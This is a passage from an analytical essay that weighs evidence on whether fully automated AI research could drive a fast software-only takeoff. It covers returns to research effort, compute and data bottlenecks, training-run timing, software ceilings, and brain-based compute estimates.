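The most important bias for a takeoff on fixed hardware runs in the opposite direction. All the AI estimates come from years in which developers were rapidly adding computing power. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, work well only at large scale. If growth in computing power made some of the measured software progress possible, *r* would be lower once that growth stopped. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that one simple adjustment for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments divides their estimates by about three, which puts them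 all below 1.

The evidence is therefore compatible with both acceleration and fading. It gives a moderate reason to expect *r* to exceed 1 if AI labour can fully replace human labour and nothing else runs short, but it can't show how long *r* would stay there. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are.

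### From acceleration to a date

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, but not necessarily within a year. In an example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

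The first doubling is set at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months.

The effect is much less dramatic in the first year. The same equation gives about 3.7 doublings in software efficiency, compared with 2.7 at a constant pace, so software becomes about 13 times as efficient instead of about 6 times.

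The last column of the table shows what happens when *r* is below 1, using the chess estimate of 0.83. To get this value, we keep β at 1.01 and lower λ to 0.84, which is an illustrative choice. Each doubling then takes about 13% longer than the one before.

| Months after full automation | Doublings at a constant pace | Doublings if *r* = 1.39 | Doublings if *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
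| 12 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 5.3 | no finite answer | 4.3 |

After six months, the three cases are still hard to tell apart. After a year, the growth rate is 2.7 times its starting value if *r* is 1.39 and about three-quarters of it if *r* is 0.83. With the higher value, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months, so almost all of the acceleration comes between month 12 and month 19. Real growth can't become infinite, because computers can only run so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

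Whether this takeoff counts as fast therefore depends on the time limit. Under the one-year limit, it is fast only if superintelligence takes no more than about 3.7 doublings after AI reaches expert level at AI research, and no one has measured how many it would take. Under the two-year limit, it is fast however many doublings superintelligence takes, as long as *r* stays above 1 until then.

With fixed hardware, a 13-fold gain in the first year of fully automated research would also be smaller than the growth in effective compute in an ordinary recent year. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute of AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, that makes effective compute grow 25- to 32-fold a year. In reality, developers would keep adding chips, so hardware and efficiency would both contribute to growth.

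### The starting pace and the size of λ

Two assumptions in this example strongly affect how long the takeoff lasts. One is that research starts at today's pace on the day it becomes fully automated. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the AI workforce suggests that it could start faster. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word-fragments, a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The true number could be about ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

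If full automation immediately raised the pace to 1.6 times today's, every period in the example would shrink by the same factor. The equation would then reach infinity just before month 12, so the takeoff would also pass the one-year test. A far larger workforce could plausibly provide such a small initial boost, although the limits on experiments would reduce the workforce's effect.

The value of λ has the opposite effect. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers get in each other's way, and Tadepalli doesn't allow λ to be above 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding research effort. If λ and β are both half as large, their ratio *r* is still 1.39, so progress still accelerates. But how quickly it accelerates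 depends on λ − β, which falls to about 0.195. The first year then brings only 3.0 doublings, and reaching a tenfold pace takes 32 months instead of 17.

Davidson and Houlden guess that a software-driven explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. They count total progress at recent rates and, in the paper's simulation, assume that half of it has come from more computing and half from better software. They hold computing constant, so software has to make up for computing's half, and three years of total progress requires about six years' worth of software progress.

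At one doubling every 4.5 months, six years contains 16 doublings, compared with 3.7 in the first year of Chan and colleagues' example. In the equation, an initial 1.6-fold boost is enough to close the gap. But 16 doublings would make software about 65,000 times as efficient, and *r* would have to stay high throughout. The 60% is a reasonable guess about the speed of progress if AI research becomes automated, but it isn't an estimate of *f*, because three years of progress may or may not be enough to reach superintelligence.

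### How strong the loop is today

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research effort, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

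They set the returns at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing have each grown roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past models scored about 0.065 points higher on the index for each 1% increase in training compute, and they assume that a 1% increase in efficiency has the same effect. To keep the loop going, a 0.065-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point.

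The nearest real-world comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and a study by METR's Joel Becker and colleagues found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in their productivity. A fourfold increase over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase.

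Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It comes from a survey in which employees judged their own productivity, and nobody compared similar work done with and without AI. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. If those figures applied to the same 16 points, they would imply a gain of 2% to 4% per point.

Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would overstate the increase in research effort, because research also needs computing for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or about 3% per point.

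This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff reported larger productivity gains than the nearly twofold speed-up in METR's assessment of the company. That is a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Leading AI companies have been adding chips and staff very quickly, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without this growth.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the loop is still weak. First, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably grown during that time. Suppose, for example, that productivity rose 1.4-fold over the first 10 points, then reached four times its starting level over the last 6. The recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

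Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI also suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though this measures how much the company uses AI in its research, not how much the research benefits.

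The other reason is that the 15% threshold assumes returns to research (*r*) of exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, and even the average gain of 9% exceeds it. With the chess estimate, it rises to about 19%. The two methods measure research effort differently, so these aren't strict corrections, but uncertainty about *r* makes any test of the loop's present strength uncertain too.

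In August 2025, METR published forecasts of the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. These forecasts predate the productivity gains of 2026, so they are probably too low now. The calibration suggests only that AI was probably not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and that it may be approaching one.

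### More researchers or better researchers

All the calculations above represent AI progress as a single number. In the growth equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. With a fixed supply of chips and people, research accelerates only if capability and efficiency both grow fast enough, and rapid growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other.

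If AI can do only half of research tasks, people's work on the other half becomes the bottleneck, even if efficiency improves without limit. How far research output can rise then depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about this, output can rise at most about sixfold. The limit is about 370-fold if AI can do 90% of the tasks, but only 2.2-fold if it can do 26%, the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic under human supervision.

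Now suppose that AI learns to do every task but doesn't get any more efficient. If a developer has enough chips to do the work of 1,000 researchers and employs 100 people, its total research effort can't exceed the equivalent of 1,100 researchers. Learning new tasks only spreads the same computing power over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

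Each condition has its own version of *r*, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first continuous growth rate, 0.92, by the second, 0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's 96 tasks to estimate how much research work falls within a given horizon. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives an *r* of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

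The capability estimate measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a person. The agents' poor research judgment in the shadow evaluations casts doubt on this assumption. The estimate has some margin for error, since *r* is still about 1.4 if the spread of task lengths has its lowest plausible value, or if extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another. If both are true, *r* falls to about 0.5.

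To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency grew too slowly in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges used. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, so an acceleration might not happen even when both conditions hold.

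A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The public debate might suggest the reverse, since it mostly concerns which research tasks AI can and can't do. An acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Efficiency is also where the estimates differ most. Tadepalli's main source for the cost of running models implies that efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but it covers only a few openly available models over a short period. Chan and colleagues cite price data in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. If software alone accounted for a ninefold annual gain, the *r* for efficiency would be about 2.6 instead of 1.07. The AI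 companies have records that could settle this, and publishing them would reduce the uncertainty more than another estimate based on paper counts would.

Tadepalli's model also implies that an acceleration could begin before AI matches human experts. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100% but never reaches it, and progress can still accelerate if that share and efficiency both grow quickly enough. If the acceleration began that early, AI progress would already be faster than it is today when the takeoff started, and the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would be too long.

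## Checking what could slow or stop the acceleration

The growth equation's only inputs are existing software and research labour. AI research also needs chips for experiments, training data and time for training runs. A shortage of any of these could end an acceleration even if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method requires training models with it. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have far more ideas than they could test. How much this would slow progress depends on how many experiments they could avoid by thinking, for example by designing experiments better or choosing more carefully what to test.

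Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily computing and labour can replace each other. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies raise their ratio of computing to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, that fixed supply puts an upper limit on research effort, however many researchers there are.

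The table shows the factor by which total research effort grows when the number of researchers rises and computing stays fixed. It gives computing two-thirds of the initial weight, as Ho and Whitfill do for OpenAI.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | none |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

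In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case means for a takeoff on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort, which is 3 when that share is a third. None of the central estimates of *r* is that high. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then produce an explosion without help from AI.

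They estimated σ in two ways from what four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers.

One version counts raw computing. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

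The other version counts experiments close to the size of a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that nothing else could replace them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

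The evidence doesn't clearly favour either version, and both use only 27 observations. The version based on raw computing has better data, but if raw computing were the right unit, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. The version based on large experiments depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run has never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it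 changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that experiments can be small. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. A fixed reduction like this doesn't remove the limit, because the number of tests still can't grow beyond that. The limit goes away only if AI researchers keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but they may learn little from low-compute tests about what works in the largest models.

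### Improvements that work only at large scale

Computing power may also have produced some of the past progress that forecasters attribute to better ideas. An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible by removing innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than half. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for language models. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team couldn't test raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

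They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 to an extrapolated 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Dividing computing better between larger models and more training text added another 3.7-fold gain, and this change also matters more at large scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, which leaves a 6.5-fold gap.

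The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer trained for the study had only 29 million parameters. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything developed since 2023. But its basic finding counts against a takeoff on a fixed number of chips, because part of the measured progress came from buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability, *C*, equals algorithmic efficiency, *A*, times training compute, *T*. Their alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. The numbers here are illustrative:

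| Step | *A* | *T* | *C* = A × T | *C* = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Algorithms become twice as good | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms improve another 100-fold | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Training compute grows tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the alternative model, the 100-fold improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability until training compute grows. If hardware were fixed, capability would stay at 100 even with many automated researchers.

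Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why this case may be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or automated researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Nobody knows how productive that search would be.

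Gundlach and colleagues' results imply efficiency gains of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In a rough calculation, estimating *r* from the slower rate multiplies it by 0.44, which lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.84. This correction is probably too large, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips would still be working at today's scale, where a new invention as good as the transformer would immediately improve efficiency.

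Scale also affects which ideas researchers can find. Some changes that improve large models help small ones only modestly, or even make them worse, so a developer that can't run large tests may never discover them.

### Data and the limits of checkable tasks

According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Expert demonstrations won't fill the gap for long, because people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are.

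Models that learn from their own attempts at checkable tasks don't need this data. AI research suits that method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to stop AI from getting better at the measurable parts of AI research.

A lack of good feedback could still stop AI from becoming superintelligent. In biology, much of the feedback comes from laboratory work that is slow, noisy and expensive. Many other kinds of work have no clear test of success at all. Ord argues that even with unlimited computing, current methods might fail in fields where no algorithm can rate the quality of the output. Even if efficiency rose without limit, an AI system might not become more capable than people in every field.

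Cunningham and colleagues' mathematics allows for this outcome. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises the speed of further efficiency improvements by 1.2%, so research accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% gain reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad abilities by 0.3%. The condition for broad abilities to accelerate is that these two effects add up to more than 1. Here they add up to 0.9, so AI research speeds up while progress in everything else slows down. (The 1.2 and 0.3 are illustrative.)

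The narrow gains could still spread. Cunningham and colleagues note that a system that optimises benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. That could restart a stalled takeoff, but we can't count on it happening within a particular year.

### Tasks that resist automation

Even a system that matches experts overall will be better at improving some parts of AI than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. In one of their examples, training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of the original, and no further improvement in it can bring the total below 50%. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can't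 become more than twice as fast.

They cite a METR experiment that shows a similar pattern. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress mostly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, and a stronger agent might get further before stopping.

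Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, offer the most general reply. They model the economy as a network of research sectors, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. This technological loop runs alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottleneck tasks don't change this result as long as automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would hold back progress.

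In this network, the software loop doesn't have to be strong enough on its own. Suppose explosive growth requires a combined strength above 1, and the software loop contributes 0.7. If better AI also brings in money for more chips and data, and that adds 0.4, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

The hardware loop is much slower. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. A six-year takeoff is too slow to meet either the one-year or the two-year test, so the simulation is better evidence that superintelligence would eventually follow automated research than that the takeoff would be fast. Politics could slow this loop further. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

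### The time each round of improvement takes

A new model can't help with research until its developer has trained it, but the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the length of one pass through the improvement loop, and proves that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is finite too. Capability can reach infinity in a finite period only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into it. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all be over within four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total length has no limit.

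If the rounds shrink quickly enough, the size of the gains hardly matters, and each gain can even be smaller than the last as long as their sum has no upper limit. But if the rounds don't shrink quickly enough, no gains are large enough, even if each is vastly bigger than the last.

This leaves a kind of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord gives the example of growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued for a year, the total would be about 310 times its starting value, and however long it continued, the total would never become infinite. The standard equation misses this case because anything in it that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Once rounds take time, faster-than-exponential growth normally stays finite.

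The table shows how three-month training runs would affect Chan and colleagues' example with an *r* of 1.39, if the automated researchers stay the same throughout each round and everything they discover goes into the model that replaces them at the end. The figures are the number of times software efficiency doubles.

| Months after full automation | Constant pace | No delay | One-month rounds | Three-month rounds |
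|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 5.3 | no finite answer | about 14 | 6.7 |

With three-month rounds, progress in the first year is slightly slower than at today's pace, because the improvements get harder while the researchers stay the same. The acceleration still happens, but mostly after the second year. Shortening the rounds to one month restores much of the acceleration by month 24.

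Some discoveries don't have to wait for the next training run. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and better methods let them reach the same capability with a shorter run. More efficient ways of running a model might also help immediately. Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that surrounds its own model. But these fast loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself also gets better. Chan and colleagues also think it's unclear how much the workarounds can help.

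Ord expects that automation will shorten the rounds until they reach some minimum. Progress would then settle into a very fast exponential and later level off. Progress would still be fast enough for concern. If automation made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### How far software alone could go

Acceleration on a fixed set of chips must end when the software gets close to the best those chips can run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a software explosion starting with GPT-6 could span a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency (16.6 doublings), though diminishing returns could stop it earlier.

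We can use this to check Davidson and Houlden's guesses about the size of an explosion. Compressing three years of AI progress into one takes 16 doublings, which barely fit under the ceiling. They gave a 20% chance to compressing ten years into one, which at the same pace would take about 53 doublings, or a roughly 10-million-billion-fold gain. That 20% guess makes sense only if the true ceiling is far higher, or if a year of progress requires much less software improvement than this calculation assumes.

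A ceiling doesn't have to slow progress much until progress gets close to it. In the standard S-shaped curve, which Ord uses as an example, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. If software could become at most 100,000 times as efficient, then after a 10,000-fold gain its efficiency would still be growing at about 90% of the rate it would have without a ceiling.

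But Ord lists ceilings besides efficiency, set by the type of chip, the type of algorithm, the available training data and intelligence itself. The last is a limit because even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. An explosion could also stall early because of a flaw in the system that started it. Whether a ceiling prevents superintelligence depends on how far above the best humans it lies, which we can't tell from a gain in efficiency.

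### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have given too little evidence for it. He says that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in abilities such as playing chess.

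Historical evidence supports Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. They answer that automation would supply that labour. After full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The condition that *r* must exceed 1 already accounts for the growing difficulty of ideas, so Thorstad's point is a reason to doubt particular estimates of *r* but doesn't show that *r* is below 1.

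The objection about linear gains is weaker, because it depends on the scale used. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, which Ord points out are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. A steady gain of 100 points a year looks linear, but it multiplies those odds by about 1.8 every year. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. A takeoff depends on how much a more capable system speeds up the next round of research, which chess ratings don't measure.

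Thorstad's demand for stronger evidence is harder to answer. The estimates of *r* come from a short period in which people did the research and computing grew rapidly. Ord shows that returns measured over any limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the pattern of growth may change later. The models show only that a fast takeoff is possible under plausible assumptions, which is much weaker than showing that it is likely.

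### What this does to the speed probability

These frictions don't all lower *f* by the same amount, and the effect of some depends on whether the limit is one year or two. The effect sizes in the table are judgments.

| Friction | Effect on *f*, one-year limit | Effect on *f*, two-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for experiments | large reduction | large reduction |
| Gains that need large scale | moderate reduction | moderate reduction |
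| Data and uncheckable tasks | moderate reduction | moderate reduction |
| Tasks that resist automation | small reduction | small reduction |
| Length of training runs | large reduction | moderate reduction |
| Ceilings on software | small reduction | small reduction |

Limited computing for experiments could prevent an acceleration altogether, so it justifies a large reduction in *f*. If Whitfill and Wu's two versions are equally likely to be right, the part of *f* that depends on software alone should fall by about half. New chips would help only gradually. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but research has needed roughly that much growth just to keep up its present pace.

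Tasks that resist automation reduce *f* only slightly because *f* covers only cases where AI already matches human experts at AI research. If AI still lacks judgment or some other skill, it hasn't reached that point, and the obstacle lowers the arrival probability, *a*, instead. Counting the obstacle fully in both would understate the probability of a fast takeoff.

Multiplying all six reductions together would also be a mistake, because they are not independent. A method for predicting large-scale results from small tests would ease the shortage of experiments and help researchers find improvements that appear only at scale. More efficient training would shorten training runs and leave more chips free for experiments. If one of these limits is weak, the others probably are too, so *f* should be higher than separate reductions would suggest.

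## What the human brain shows about machine intelligence

Shortages of chips, data and training time limit AI research because of how developers build AI today. A person can learn to do AI research without a data centre or trillions of words of text, so the human brain is evidence of what a better method might achieve. This evidence is relevant to both the arrival probability, *a*, and the speed probability, *f*, but for different reasons.

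### The existence proof

The basic argument has four premises:

1. Brains are physical systems that work by ordinary physics and chemistry.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence. The same person can learn to farm, argue a legal case or design a computer chip.
3. A brain does this on about 20 watts, from a genome that holds about 750 megabytes of information and from one lifetime of experience.
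4. Nothing known to science reserves this ability to living tissue.

People draw three conclusions from these premises, and the premises don't support them equally well.

The best-supported conclusion from the human brain is that a machine can be generally intelligent. To reject it, someone would have to show that brains depend on something no machine could reproduce, and nobody has. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that a powerful enough computer could do any cognitive task a brain can do, and asks how powerful it would have to be.

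It is less certain that a machine could run on as little power and learn from as little experience as a person does. A person starts learning with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers.

The premises barely support the conclusion that people will find the method soon. Birds showed throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the first powered aeroplane didn't fly until 1903.

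The argument affects *a* mostly through *q*, the chance that AI reaches expert-level research between 2033 and 2045 if it hasn't done so earlier. The argument removes one reason for setting *q* close to zero, the possibility that general machine intelligence is impossible. Someone can still choose a low *q* because finding a new method might take more than thirteen years.

The brain also proves only that human-level intelligence is possible. The claim that superintelligence is possible needs a further argument, for example that engineers could build something like a brain but larger or faster.

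### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match a brain. The method he trusts most estimates how many operations a second it would take to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what they do. Another starts with the computing power machines need to do roughly the same job as one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third sets an upper bound from the brain's energy supply, using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature.

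The first method suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second is enough. A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 2×10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal (an illustrative assumption), the total is 10^13 to 2×10^17 operations a second.

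Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. His estimates are of what would suffice with the right software, so a more efficient program might need less.

By this measure, computing power is already cheap. In 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10^14 FLOP a second, so ten of them would reach Carlsmith's central figure for about $100,000. Memory and the speed of moving data could still be obstacles. More importantly, the figure covers only running a trained system, and training one takes far more computing.

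### One lifetime or all of evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the brain to estimate the training compute for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, is the total computation a brain does while a person grows up. About 10^15 FLOP a second over 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, gives 10^24 FLOP.

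Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model from 2025. That is about 500 times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, yet Grok 4 can't do everything a human expert can. The multiple depends on the estimate of the brain's speed, and across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second, it runs from 50,000 down to 5. If the brain instead performed 10^21 FLOP a second, a lifetime would come to 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times what xAI used to train Grok 4.

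AI systems have also trained on far more experience than people get. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players can compete at its level after a few years of practice.

One explanation is that much better learning algorithms exist and the brain uses one. Then software could improve about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before it used computing as efficiently as the brain does. In Chan and colleagues' example with an *r* of 1.39, nine doublings take about 17 months. That would raise *f*, particularly under the two-year limit, because an acceleration could go far before reaching a ceiling. Steven Byrnes's scenario of a sudden jump to brain-like AI also depends on this explanation.

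The other explanation is that evolution supplied the missing training. Babies may be born with a sense of what faces look like, how objects move and how languages are structured, all of which a language model has to learn from data. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation this preparation took. She assumes that, on average, 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment and that each had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing about 10^4 FLOP a second. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP a second for roughly 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. This leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment.

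Whatever evolution discovered about building brains had to fit in the genome, which is 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. Even by the lower estimate of 10^14 synapses, the brain has about 17,000 synapses for every bit, so genes can't specify its connections one by one. They must mostly specify how the brain grows and learns, along with some compact built-in knowledge.

But a short answer can still be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can take an enormous number of guesses. The genome's size shows that a compact recipe for intelligence exists, though finding it could take anything from a modest research programme to a large part of 10^41 FLOP. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the debate, Yudkowsky puts the right comparison somewhere between a human childhood and evolution. He is probably right, but that range spans seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

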